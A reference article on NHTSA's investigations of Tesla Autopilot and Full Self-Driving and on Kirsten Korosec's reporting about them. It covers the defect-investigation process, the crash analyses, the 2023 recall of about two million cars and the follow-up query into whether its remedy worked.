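# Kirsten Korosec's coverage of NHTSA investigations into Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

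## Who Kirsten Korosec is and how US vehicle defect investigations work

Kirsten Korosec is a journalist who covers transportation for TechCrunch, a technology news site. Since at least 2016 she has reported on investigations of Tesla's driver assistance software by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. The software steers the car and controls its speed, but a human must keep watching the road. NHTSA first investigated it in 2016, after a fatal crash in Florida. The agency investigated it again in 2021 over crashes with parked emergency vehicles, and in 2024 over how Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility.

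### Korosec's career

Korosec came to the subject from business reporting. She spent five and a half years at CBS Interactive and BNET, freelanced for The Verge and MIT's Technology Review among others, and began contributing to Fortune in March 2014, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists. Her beat at Fortune was broad, and her author page there lists stories from June 2018 alone on Tesla layoffs, General Motors' hands-free driving system, a breach at a DNA testing company and the sale of the maker of Necco Wafers. TechCrunch hired her in 2018 to cover autos and transportation.

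On January 25, 2021, Korosec announced that she had become TechCrunch's transportation editor. Her mission was to expand the coverage, and she was looking for freelancers, including a daily beat reporter, so TechCrunch stories about Tesla after that date are not necessarily hers. The CES trade show's page *Kirsten Korosec* gives her a broader title, transportation and climate tech editor, and lists her as co-host of the Equity podcast and co-founder of The Autonocast, a podcast on transportation technology.

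The Autonocast has followed the safety agencies closely. One guest was Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls. The topics listed in the notes to that episode, *NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy*, include the board's findings on a series of Autopilot crashes. The notes describe the show's coverage, and Korosec's own views are harder to find. The description of *Kirsten Korosec on the Rocky Road for Self-Driving Cars* (2020), a podcast on which she was a guest, attributes to her the view that the road to mass autonomy will be "long, chaotic and complex".

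This reference draws directly on only two of Korosec's articles, both published in Fortune, in July 2016 and January 2017. Its information about TechCrunch's coverage comes entirely from other outlets, and its information about the investigations comes from NHTSA documents.

### Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The industry sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), NHTSA defines a Level 1 system as one that can assist with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can control both at once in some circumstances, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in some circumstances, and the driver has to take over only when the system signals.

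Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in who is responsible for watching the road. A car can drive on the highway for an hour without help and still be Level 2, because the driver was supposed to be watching the whole time.

Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the agency's first Autopilot investigation, describes the system's two parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a chosen time gap behind a slower vehicle. Autosteer uses the lane markings and the vehicle ahead to keep the car centered in its lane. Cruise control alone is Level 1, and adding Autosteer makes it Level 2. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on anywhere.

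A driver engagement system, made up of sensors, warnings and penalties, was meant to keep the driver attentive. In 2016 it mainly sensed small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands or other sign of engagement for long enough, it showed a visual alert, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a stronger chime 10 seconds after that. If the driver still did not respond within five seconds, the car gradually slowed in its lane. A September 2016 update added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver kept ignoring the alerts.

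Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla later sold as "Beta" and then as "Supervised", is the more capable option. KQED described Autopilot as "a fancy version of cruise control", while Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has billed FSD as able to drive without human intervention. FSD attempts far more than lane keeping. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), investigators told Tesla they would assess how FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Despite its name, FSD still requires a supervising driver, so it is also Level 2.

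Korosec (2017) pointed out this gap early, writing in *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Has Made Its Cars 40% Safer* that new Teslas had hardware and software that would "(eventually)" let them drive themselves, and adding, "The important word here is eventually."

### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), which had a little over 90 staff in 2020, runs the investigations. It looks for defects that create an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (NHTSA, 2020) explains the procedure for general readers.

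ODI starts with data from owners, who file more than 6,000 complaints in an average month, and from manufacturers, which submit injury claims, field reports and warranty figures. To decide whether to investigate, staff weigh how bad the consequence is, how often it happens, and whether the driver would notice the fault in time. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. In the generic version of ODI's risk matrix, a fault that can kill enters the red zone at the second of five frequency levels if it gives no warning, and at the fourth if a typical driver would notice it.

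Few problems reach a formal investigation, partly because manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal talks with the agency. In 2019 ODI received 75,267 complaints, opened 37 investigations and oversaw 966 recalls.

NHTSA also collects data on driver assistance through its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. A company must report a Level 2 crash within five days of learning of it if the system was engaged at any time within the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent anyone to a hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year and announced that it was planning a rule to make the order part of its regulations.

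Counts of these reports can help investigators decide where to look, but they should not be used to rank manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the counts cannot be turned into crash rates.

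Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the narrative can be valuable for understanding how a crash happened.

A formal defect investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. ODI publishes a short "opening resume" that defines the problem, then sends the manufacturer an information request for technical documents and records of similar incidents. If the answers leave too much unresolved, ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which investigators may test vehicles, commission outside studies and question rival manufacturers for comparison.

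After either stage, ODI can close the case or press for a recall, usually by negotiating with the manufacturer. If the evidence is strong and the manufacturer has not acted, a panel of agency experts may review the case before ODI sends a recall request letter. NHTSA can also formally find a defect and order a recall, and the Justice Department can go to court to compel one. Most cases end earlier, when the manufacturer files a recall itself. NHTSA calls this an "influenced recall", and it works legally like any other recall.

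Once a manufacturer knows, or should know, of a safety defect, it has five working days to file a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the planned remedy. The company must notify owners within 60 days of filing, fix the problem for free, and report for at least six quarters on how many vehicles it has repaired.

Manufacturers can fix a software defect without a garage visit by sending new code to the car over the air, and this still legally counts as a recall. In February 2023, for example, NPR's *Nearly 363,000 cars are recalled by Tesla to fix self-driving flaws* (2023) covered a recall in which Tesla was rolling out a fix to FSD.

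The harder case is a software fix without a recall. Tesla updated Autopilot online in the fall of 2021 to improve its detection of emergency lights, and NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall, as Krisher (2022) reported for the Associated Press. The episode notes for The Autonocast's *Missy Cummings Goes To Washington* (2021) called a Tesla update from that period a "stealth OTA recall" ("OTA" for over the air). The car gets the same code either way, but without a filing there is no public description of the defect, no recall notice to owners, and no official remedy for the agency to check later.

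In that later check, called a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether a recall's remedy is adequate. A current one concerns the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 and reported that a software update had reached every affected vehicle by November 17. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date, so it opened a recall query on November 6, 2026.

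The table sets NHTSA's target times, from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, beside the papers a reporter can read at each point.

| Stage | Target | Public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and crash reports | None | Complaints without personal details; monthly crash data |
| Preliminary evaluation | 8 months | Opening resume, information request, redacted reply, closing resume |
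| Engineering analysis | 18 months | The same, plus any requests to other manufacturers |
| Recall | Part 573 report within 5 working days | Part 573 report, NHTSA's acknowledgement letter and summary |
| Recall query | 8 months | Opening resume naming the recall in question, requests and replies, closing resume |

An opening resume records what ODI suspects, so a reporter who treats it as a finding overstates the evidence. The information request often reveals more, because its questions show which theory the investigators are pursuing. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), for instance, investigators told Tesla they were examining what FSD itself could detect when visibility drops.

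An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA had not fully established and applied its own risk-based process for investigating defects (*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, 2023).

### The first Autopilot investigation

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, yet he neither braked nor steered. The car's automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake. On June 28, ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE16-007, covering 43,781 cars.

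The nine-page information request became public on July 12, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Highway Safety Agency Puts Questions to Tesla Over Autopilot Crash* (2016). The same day, Korosec (2016) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Is Sticking With Autopilot* that Musk planned to educate customers about the system and would not disable it. She correctly noted that information requests like this one are standard in a formal defect investigation. She also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into a $2 billion share sale made eleven days after the crash, when Tesla had told regulators about the death but not its shareholders.

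ODI closed the case on January 19, 2017, within what is now its eight-month target. It had identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. The qualifier "as designed" is important. Tesla's system had missed the truck, but other manufacturers' systems would very likely have missed it too. ODI asked a dozen manufacturers whether their emergency braking was designed to stop for vehicles crossing the car's path, and none indicated that it was. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target.

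Under a 1975 court ruling, a risk from owners misusing a car can still count as a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. ODI considered a distraction of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable, and ordered Tesla to explain what misuse the company had anticipated. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. ODI concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to deal with the unreasonable part of that risk. This conclusion covered one version of the warnings, on cars that had been using Autopilot for little more than a year, and NHTSA wrote that it would keep watching the issue.

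The report also said that Tesla's rate of crashes with air bag deployment had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, a figure that made headlines. Korosec's headline said Autopilot had made the cars "40% safer", a stronger claim than the data could support. According to the report's footnotes, the rates cover all miles before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before they received the software. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* later disputed the figure.

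Korosec's story was more careful about the limits of the technology. She explained that emergency braking could not reliably handle crossing traffic, and that some owners were pushing Autopilot beyond what it was built for. But she opened by writing that the investigation had "done more than exonerate the automaker". She also expected Tesla's new hardware to fix the braking problem, though NHTSA had studied only the older system.

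ODI wrote that it had identified no safety-related defect trend "at this time", but that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". Korosec did not mention this caveat, and she was not alone. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, quoted it to counter a Bloomberg report that Autopilot had been "vindicated". NHTSA also reserved the right to take further action, and in August 2021 it opened a new investigation, as Krisher (2021) reported in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*.

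## From crashes with emergency vehicles to the recall of two million cars

NHTSA opened the new investigation, PE21-020, on August 13, 2021. Since January 2018, eleven Teslas had driven into scenes where first responders were already working and hit at least one vehicle there. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. NHTSA's opening summary, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), states that most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with warning lights, flares, road cones or an illuminated arrow board. Investigators had confirmed that every car was using Autopilot, or cruise control alone, as it approached.

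The case covered about 765,000 cars from model years 2014 to 2021, almost everything Tesla had sold in the United States in that time, as Krisher reported. ODI listed crashes but no owner complaints about the problem.

Krisher's story began with Autopilot's trouble spotting parked emergency vehicles. ODI planned to examine what the system could detect, as well as how Tesla monitored drivers and kept them engaged. Over the next three years, driver attention became the main issue in the case.

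By August 31 the number of crashes had risen to twelve. In its information request that day, NHTSA (2021) asked how Tesla's software detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and emergency vehicles parked at an angle, and how low light affected it. It also asked how the car sensed a driver's attention, how long drivers could go without showing they were engaged, and what the car did when they ignored its warnings. If Autopilot could run in conditions Tesla had not intended it for, Tesla had to explain why. By mid-September NHTSA had also written to twelve other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems.

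On October 12 the agency sent Tesla two more demands. One concerned the software update for emergency lights that Tesla had released without a recall. The other was a special order, a legal demand for information, about nondisclosure agreements with customers testing FSD Beta. If these agreements discouraged owners from talking, ODI could lose one of its sources.

According to the notes for the October 25 episode of Korosec's podcast, The Autonocast, the confrontation between Tesla and its regulators "continues to ratchet up". The hosts also discussed Missy Cummings, NHTSA's new special safety advisor and an outspoken critic of Autopilot's safety, and the online harassment campaign that Tesla fans had begun against her.

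### The upgrade in June 2022

On June 8, 2022, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering about 830,000 cars. Press reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Autopilot scrutiny grows as federal inquiry gets upgraded* (2022), gave totals of 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. That was three more crashes but two fewer injuries than were reported the previous August.

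According to the new resume, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), ODI removed one of the original eleven crashes, in Laguna Beach, California, because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. ODI then added six, for a total of 16. The summary box gives 14 because it counts separately two crashes that Tesla had identified, in Belmont, California, and Mount Pleasant, South Carolina. Some of the added crashes involved crash attenuator trucks, which protect road crews, so the category now included road maintenance as well as emergency scenes.

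ODI did not explain why the number of injuries fell from 17 to 15. Removing the Laguna Beach crash may account for it, but the resume doesn't give injury figures for individual crashes. The resume also gives two locations for one of the added crashes, El Paso in the text and Houston in the list of incidents.

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. In the crashes for which ODI had video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 760 feet in that time. The forward collision warning went off in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

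ODI had more detailed data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car detected hands on the wheel. Only two of the drivers received an alert from the engagement system in the five minutes before the crash, and four of the cars gave no alert during their last stretch on Autopilot.

This was a serious problem for Tesla's safeguards. Most of the drivers seem to have complied with the system by keeping their hands on the wheel, as the car required, but they still did not react to a lit emergency scene ahead. Tesla could have blamed them if they had ignored a series of warnings.

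ODI also reviewed 191 crashes of other kinds and set aside 85, either because of outside factors such as another vehicle's actions or because it had too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver didn't intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. About a quarter happened mainly because the driver was using the system where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, such as on ordinary roads or in rain, snow or ice. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

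In 2017, ODI had concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to deal with foreseeable inattention. It now had evidence from crashes that drivers could be inattentive even when the safeguards worked as designed.

### The special order on driver monitoring

In August 2022 ODI asked Tesla to explain the reasoning behind those safeguards (NHTSA, 2022). It requested the evidence that justified how long a driver could go hands-free before a warning, and every study Tesla had considered. It also asked what role the cabin camera played, whether the crashed cars showed signs of a device for defeating the monitoring, and what witnesses and experts had testified in lawsuits over Autopilot crashes.

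While that work continued, Tesla was loosening some of the controls. In 2022, Musk had agreed to a proposal to let experienced FSD Beta users turn off the "steering wheel nag", the prompt to apply force to the wheel. In June 2023, a hacker found a hidden setting that removed the prompts.

NHTSA responded on July 26 with another special order. Donaldson (2023), the agency's acting chief counsel, wrote that the setting let drivers use Autopilot "for extended periods" without a prompt. He was concerned that Tesla had put it in consumer cars, and that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew about it.

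The order required Tesla to say how many cars had the setting and in how many someone had switched it on. Tesla also had to say how to activate it, why it was in customers' cars, whether the company planned to enable it for consumers within a year, and whether any crashes or near-misses had occurred with it on. A company officer had to answer under oath by August 25. Penalties for failing to respond fully could reach $26,315 a day, up to a maximum of about $131.6 million.

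NHTSA made the order public on August 29 by posting the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023). Tesla had already answered, but its response is confidential, so the number of cars affected remains unknown.

### The recall filing

NHTSA and Tesla met several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023. According to the chronology in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), they discussed the agency's tentative conclusions, its expectation of a voluntary recall, and Tesla's proposed software changes. Tesla decided on December 5 to recall the cars and filed the report on December 12, five working days later.

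The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. It included some Model S cars from as far back as 2012 and the Model X, Model 3 and Model Y cars with Autosteer built up to December 7, 2023. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect.

Tesla described that defect narrowly, writing that in some situations with Autosteer on, the "prominence and scope" of its controls might not be enough to keep drivers from misusing it. A collision could become more likely if a driver stopped taking responsibility for the car, did not realize that Autosteer was off, or did not recognize conditions in which it might work poorly. These three risks closely match the three types of crash that NHTSA later described.

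Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve NHTSA's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Its customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, called the recall voluntary and again described the problem as misuse. The Associated Press instead put the fault in the car, describing "a defective system that's supposed to ensure drivers are paying attention" in its story in Fortune (2023).

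When NHTSA closed the case, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall filing. Both had put on record that the controls might be insufficient, but Tesla had expressly rejected NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA did not mention that rejection in its closing document.

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update that added more alerts and checks. It had reached 2,007,492 of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

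### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and explained its decision in a closing resume, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency concluded that Tesla had paired a weak driver engagement system with software that would do much of the driving. This mismatch created "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

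TechCrunch reported on the documents when ODI released them the next day. AllSides' *Critical Safety Gap* (2024) summarizes the story and attributes to TechCrunch the finding that Tesla's weak engagement system was inappropriate for Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". The summary's wording closely follows NHTSA's.

The evidence is in a separate paper, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, they used onboard video, event data recorders and data logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on accounts Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, and had video and logs for only some. The later batch is therefore weaker evidence, though NHTSA drew similar conclusions from it.

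| NHTSA's classification | Jan 2018–Aug 2022 | Aug 2022–Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently overrode Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| **Subtotal: the three main types** | **251** | **216** | **467** | **13** |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
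| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **All crashes reviewed** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

The totals of 956 crashes and 29 fatal crashes do not show how many Autopilot caused. NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956, including some in which Autopilot was not on. The remaining 467 are not a full count of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance either, because the 489 include 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, one of them fatal.

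A lower number had circulated when Tesla filed the recall. According to AARP, NHTSA's chief of recall management, Alex Ansley, indicated in a letter to Tesla that the agency had focused on 322 crashes. That is the sum of the 211 frontal crashes and the 111 overrides, so the April total appears to be higher because it includes the 145 losses of traction.

The frontal crashes were by far the most deadly, killing 14 people in 13 crashes. They include the emergency-vehicle crashes that started the investigation. NHTSA also lists 49 injuries for this group, but the true number is probably higher because its table has injury figures only for the earlier batch.

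These crashes tend to be severe because the driver is not watching when Autopilot encounters something it cannot handle, so the car hits the obstacle at close to full speed. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The circumstances resemble those of the Williston crash seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

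To test whether drivers could generally have avoided such crashes, investigators measured how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. They had enough data for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the earlier batch. In 59 of them, or 54 percent, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. In another 42, it was visible for between two and five seconds. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight crashes, and NHTSA argued that even then an attentive driver could have made the impact less severe.

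Investigators also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before the crash, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. NHTSA wrote that these drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

This is good evidence that Tesla's monitoring could miss an inattentive driver, but much weaker evidence of how often it did. Investigators looked only at crashes, so the data leave out the many times a driver was watching and braked in time. The analysis also has no comparison group of crashes in which drivers without Autopilot failed to notice something in front of them. NHTSA did not need that comparison to find a defect, but without it the analysis can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

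The override crashes involved a different kind of confusion, because turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering it, drifted out of its lane and usually ran off the road. In 43 of the 55 cases in the earlier batch, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. In the traction crashes, Autosteer was on in slippery weather, outside the conditions Tesla recommends. The car lost its grip, left the lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier.

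### How Tesla compared with other manufacturers

NHTSA used the replies from other manufacturers and its own vehicle tests to assess whether these problems were common to all Level 2 systems. It concluded that they were not and called Tesla "an industry outlier", whereas in 2017 the comparison with rivals had helped Tesla.

The clearest difference was in the steering. When a driver tried to adjust the wheel, Autopilot resisted, and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems that ODI tested let drivers steer, suspended lane centering while they did, and then resumed it automatically. Tesla's design helps explain the override crashes, and it can also discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, because even a small correction means overcoming the resistance and then turning Autosteer back on.

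NHTSA objected to the name as well. Other companies generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together. The agency argued that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much.

The steering comparison is convincing because it concerns a specific mechanism that anyone with the cars could test. The claim that Tesla's engagement system was weak by industry standards is harder to check because NHTSA's published analysis does not name the other manufacturers or give figures for how quickly their systems warned an inattentive driver.

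### The dispute over crash rates

NHTSA's analysis contains no crash rate for Autopilot. Calculating one requires a reliable count of crashes, which Tesla does not have. A Tesla can report a crash automatically only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna is undamaged by the impact. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an air bag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat belt pretensioner. Air bags deployed in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes in NHTSA's national data for 2021. ODI found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had not reported to the company.

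Most other manufacturers know even less about crashes involving their cars, which skews the Standing General Order counts. In the first batch, released in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90, although Honda had about seven times as many equipped cars on the road.

Tesla has published its own safety statistics since 2018. For the last quarter of 2023, it reported one crash for every 5.39 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1 million miles driven without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot made driving more than five times safer.

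There are two reasons not to accept this. The first is that Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that deploy an air bag or pretensioner, the same events that trigger its telemetry, as NHTSA pointed out, so they leave out most minor crashes. If only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an air bag, a rate based on air bags will be less than a fifth of the rate for all police-reported crashes, even for identical driving. Comparing Tesla's figure with a national rate for all crashes is therefore misleading. The problem is smaller when Tesla compares its own cars with and without Autopilot, because it misses minor crashes in both groups.

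The other problem, where people use the system, distorts that comparison more. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where they drive themselves. The researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age and found that cars on Autopilot crashed at about the same rate as Teslas using only their active safety features.

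In its August 2022 request, well before it closed the case, NHTSA told Tesla to explain how the company produced the statistics, including its data sources and its assumptions about road type, crash type and vehicle age. The agency also asked for the total miles that Tesla's cars had driven with the system on. In the end, NHTSA based its case on the details of individual crashes: how long the hazard was visible, what the driver did, and whether the crash was reasonably avoidable. Even if Autopilot had a lower crash rate than human drivers, Tesla could have been at fault for crashes that better monitoring would have prevented.

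## Whether the recall fixed Autopilot

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to find out whether Tesla's remedy was adequate. Tesla had begun sending the update to cars about four months earlier.

### The five parts of the remedy

The update left Autosteer available. Tesla told customers that it added controls and alerts to "further encourage" drivers to supervise the car, and that these additions depended on the car's hardware. Cars with a cabin camera and version 3 or 4 of the Autopilot hardware began receiving the update around December 12, 2023. The others had to wait for a later release.

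NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated May 6, divides the remedy into five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that Autosteer is off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls there |
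| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the moments after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the drive | A one-week suspension for repeated inattention |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the center screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

Tesla introduced the single-pull setting to address crashes in which drivers accidentally overrode Autosteer. With the setting on, an accidental override also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows more noticeably and alerts the driver to take over.

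The second change addresses only part of the problem, because drivers can still switch on Autopilot on ordinary roads and the stricter checks apply only near traffic controls. A truck turning across a rural highway, as in the Warrenton crash, might not be near one.

The suspension extends the 2016 strikeout, which lasted only for the rest of a drive. Drivers can get a strike by letting an alert escalate or by receiving frequent warnings. Three strikes make a strikeout, and drivers are suspended for a week after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. By that description, a driver needs at least nine strikes to lose Autopilot for a week. This may deter habitual offenders, but it does little about drivers whom the car doesn't warn, like most of those in the emergency-vehicle crashes that ODI studied in detail.

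### What NHTSA doubted

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the opening resume, gives four reasons for opening the query: crashes in cars that already had the update, preliminary test results, a feature that owners had to turn on themselves, and related updates that Tesla had released outside the recall. ODI counted 20 crashes, most reported under the Standing General Order, and listed no injuries or deaths. It cited no owner complaints, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024). The resume includes the Cybertruck among the vehicles under investigation, although the recall did not cover it, according to Tesla's customer page.

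In the May letter, NHTSA divided the 20 crashes into the three main types from its earlier analysis. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of traction and five involved an inadvertent override.

The override crashes bear on the single-pull setting, which Tesla left off by default on cars that received the update in the field. Owners had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers found that they could change it while driving. NHTSA did not say whether the setting was on in the five cars. It was probably off in all five, because NHTSA defines these crashes as ones in which Autosteer cancels and the cruise control stays on, and single-pull should have cancelled both. If so, the crashes are evidence that making the setting optional left some drivers with the original problem, not that the setting fails. NHTSA told Tesla to explain why single-pull was not the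 default and why owners could reverse it, and to report how many cars had it active each week.

None of the five parts deals with slippery roads, where the six losses of traction occurred. Tesla had released one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in "captive turn lanes", where the lane a car is following becomes a turn lane. It had not made either update part of the recall. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall filing.

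These updates may have made the cars safer, but outside a recall Tesla did not have to account for them publicly. NHTSA asked how much Tesla had expected each update to reduce crashes and how much it had reduced them. It also asked whether Tesla would file a recall for the updates and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

The nine frontal crashes raise doubts about the other four parts, all of which were supposed to make drivers pay more attention. NHTSA compared the warnings before and after the update at its Vehicle Research and Test Center, with the cabin camera covered for the updated version, and found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. Without the camera, the car has to rely on the steering wheel sensor, which many drivers in the earlier crashes had satisfied without reacting to the road.

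However, the test result does not show whether updated cars warn drivers sooner when the camera has a clear view, or whether larger alerts are easier to notice. NHTSA called the testing preliminary and published no timings.

Another doubt concerned the closer monitoring after activation, because Tesla had already changed the monitoring's sensitivity and the period over which the car samples the driver's behavior. NHTSA did not say whether the change made the checks stricter or looser, but it planned to examine this and any other alteration to the remedy. Tesla can alter a software remedy months after releasing it, so the results of testing one version may not apply to the version drivers are using.

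### Why 20 crashes are not enough

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the three types of crash, but not whether it made them less common.

The mix of crashes hardly changed. Frontal crashes made up 45 percent of the 20, losses of traction 30 percent and overrides 25 percent. Among the 467 crashes of these types that NHTSA had studied earlier, the shares were 45, 31 and 24 percent. A remedy that cut every type in half would also leave the mix unchanged, so the similar shares don't show that the remedy had no effect.

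A simple comparison of totals suggests the opposite. The later batch in NHTSA's earlier analysis covered about a year and included 216 crashes of these types, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in remedied cars happened over at most four and a half months, or between four and five a month. Taken at face value, that is a drop of about three-quarters.

But the comparison makes the older figure look worse than it should. Tesla sent out the update in stages, so many cars had it for only part of the period, and crashes in cars still waiting for it do not count toward the 20. Some crashes may also have been missing when NHTSA made its count. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays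 to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Investigators need to know how many miles remedied cars drove on Autopilot. Suppose, for illustration, that before the recall there was one crash of these types for every 20 million Autopilot miles. Twenty such crashes in remedied cars would be double that rate if the cars drove 200 million miles on Autopilot, but half that rate if they drove 800 million.

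NHTSA asked Tesla for these miles, broken down by model, model year and version of the Autopilot hardware. It wanted separate monthly totals with and without Autopilot in use for January 2021 to December 12, 2023. For the period after that, it wanted weekly totals in three groups: Autopilot in use with the remedy installed, Autopilot in use without the remedy, and Autopilot not in use. In a separate question, NHTSA asked about each crash Tesla knew of, including whether the car had the remedy at the time, which software it was running, how fast it was going at impact and how long before the collision it had last warned the driver.

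With both sets of data, investigators could compare crashes per mile before and after the update. They could also compare remedied and unremedied cars in the same week. This would help them interpret the losses of traction, because the 20 crashes happened between December and April, when ice and snow are more common than over the year as a whole. The breakdown by hardware is just as necessary, because Tesla updated newer cars first and a simple comparison could credit the remedy with the benefits of better hardware.

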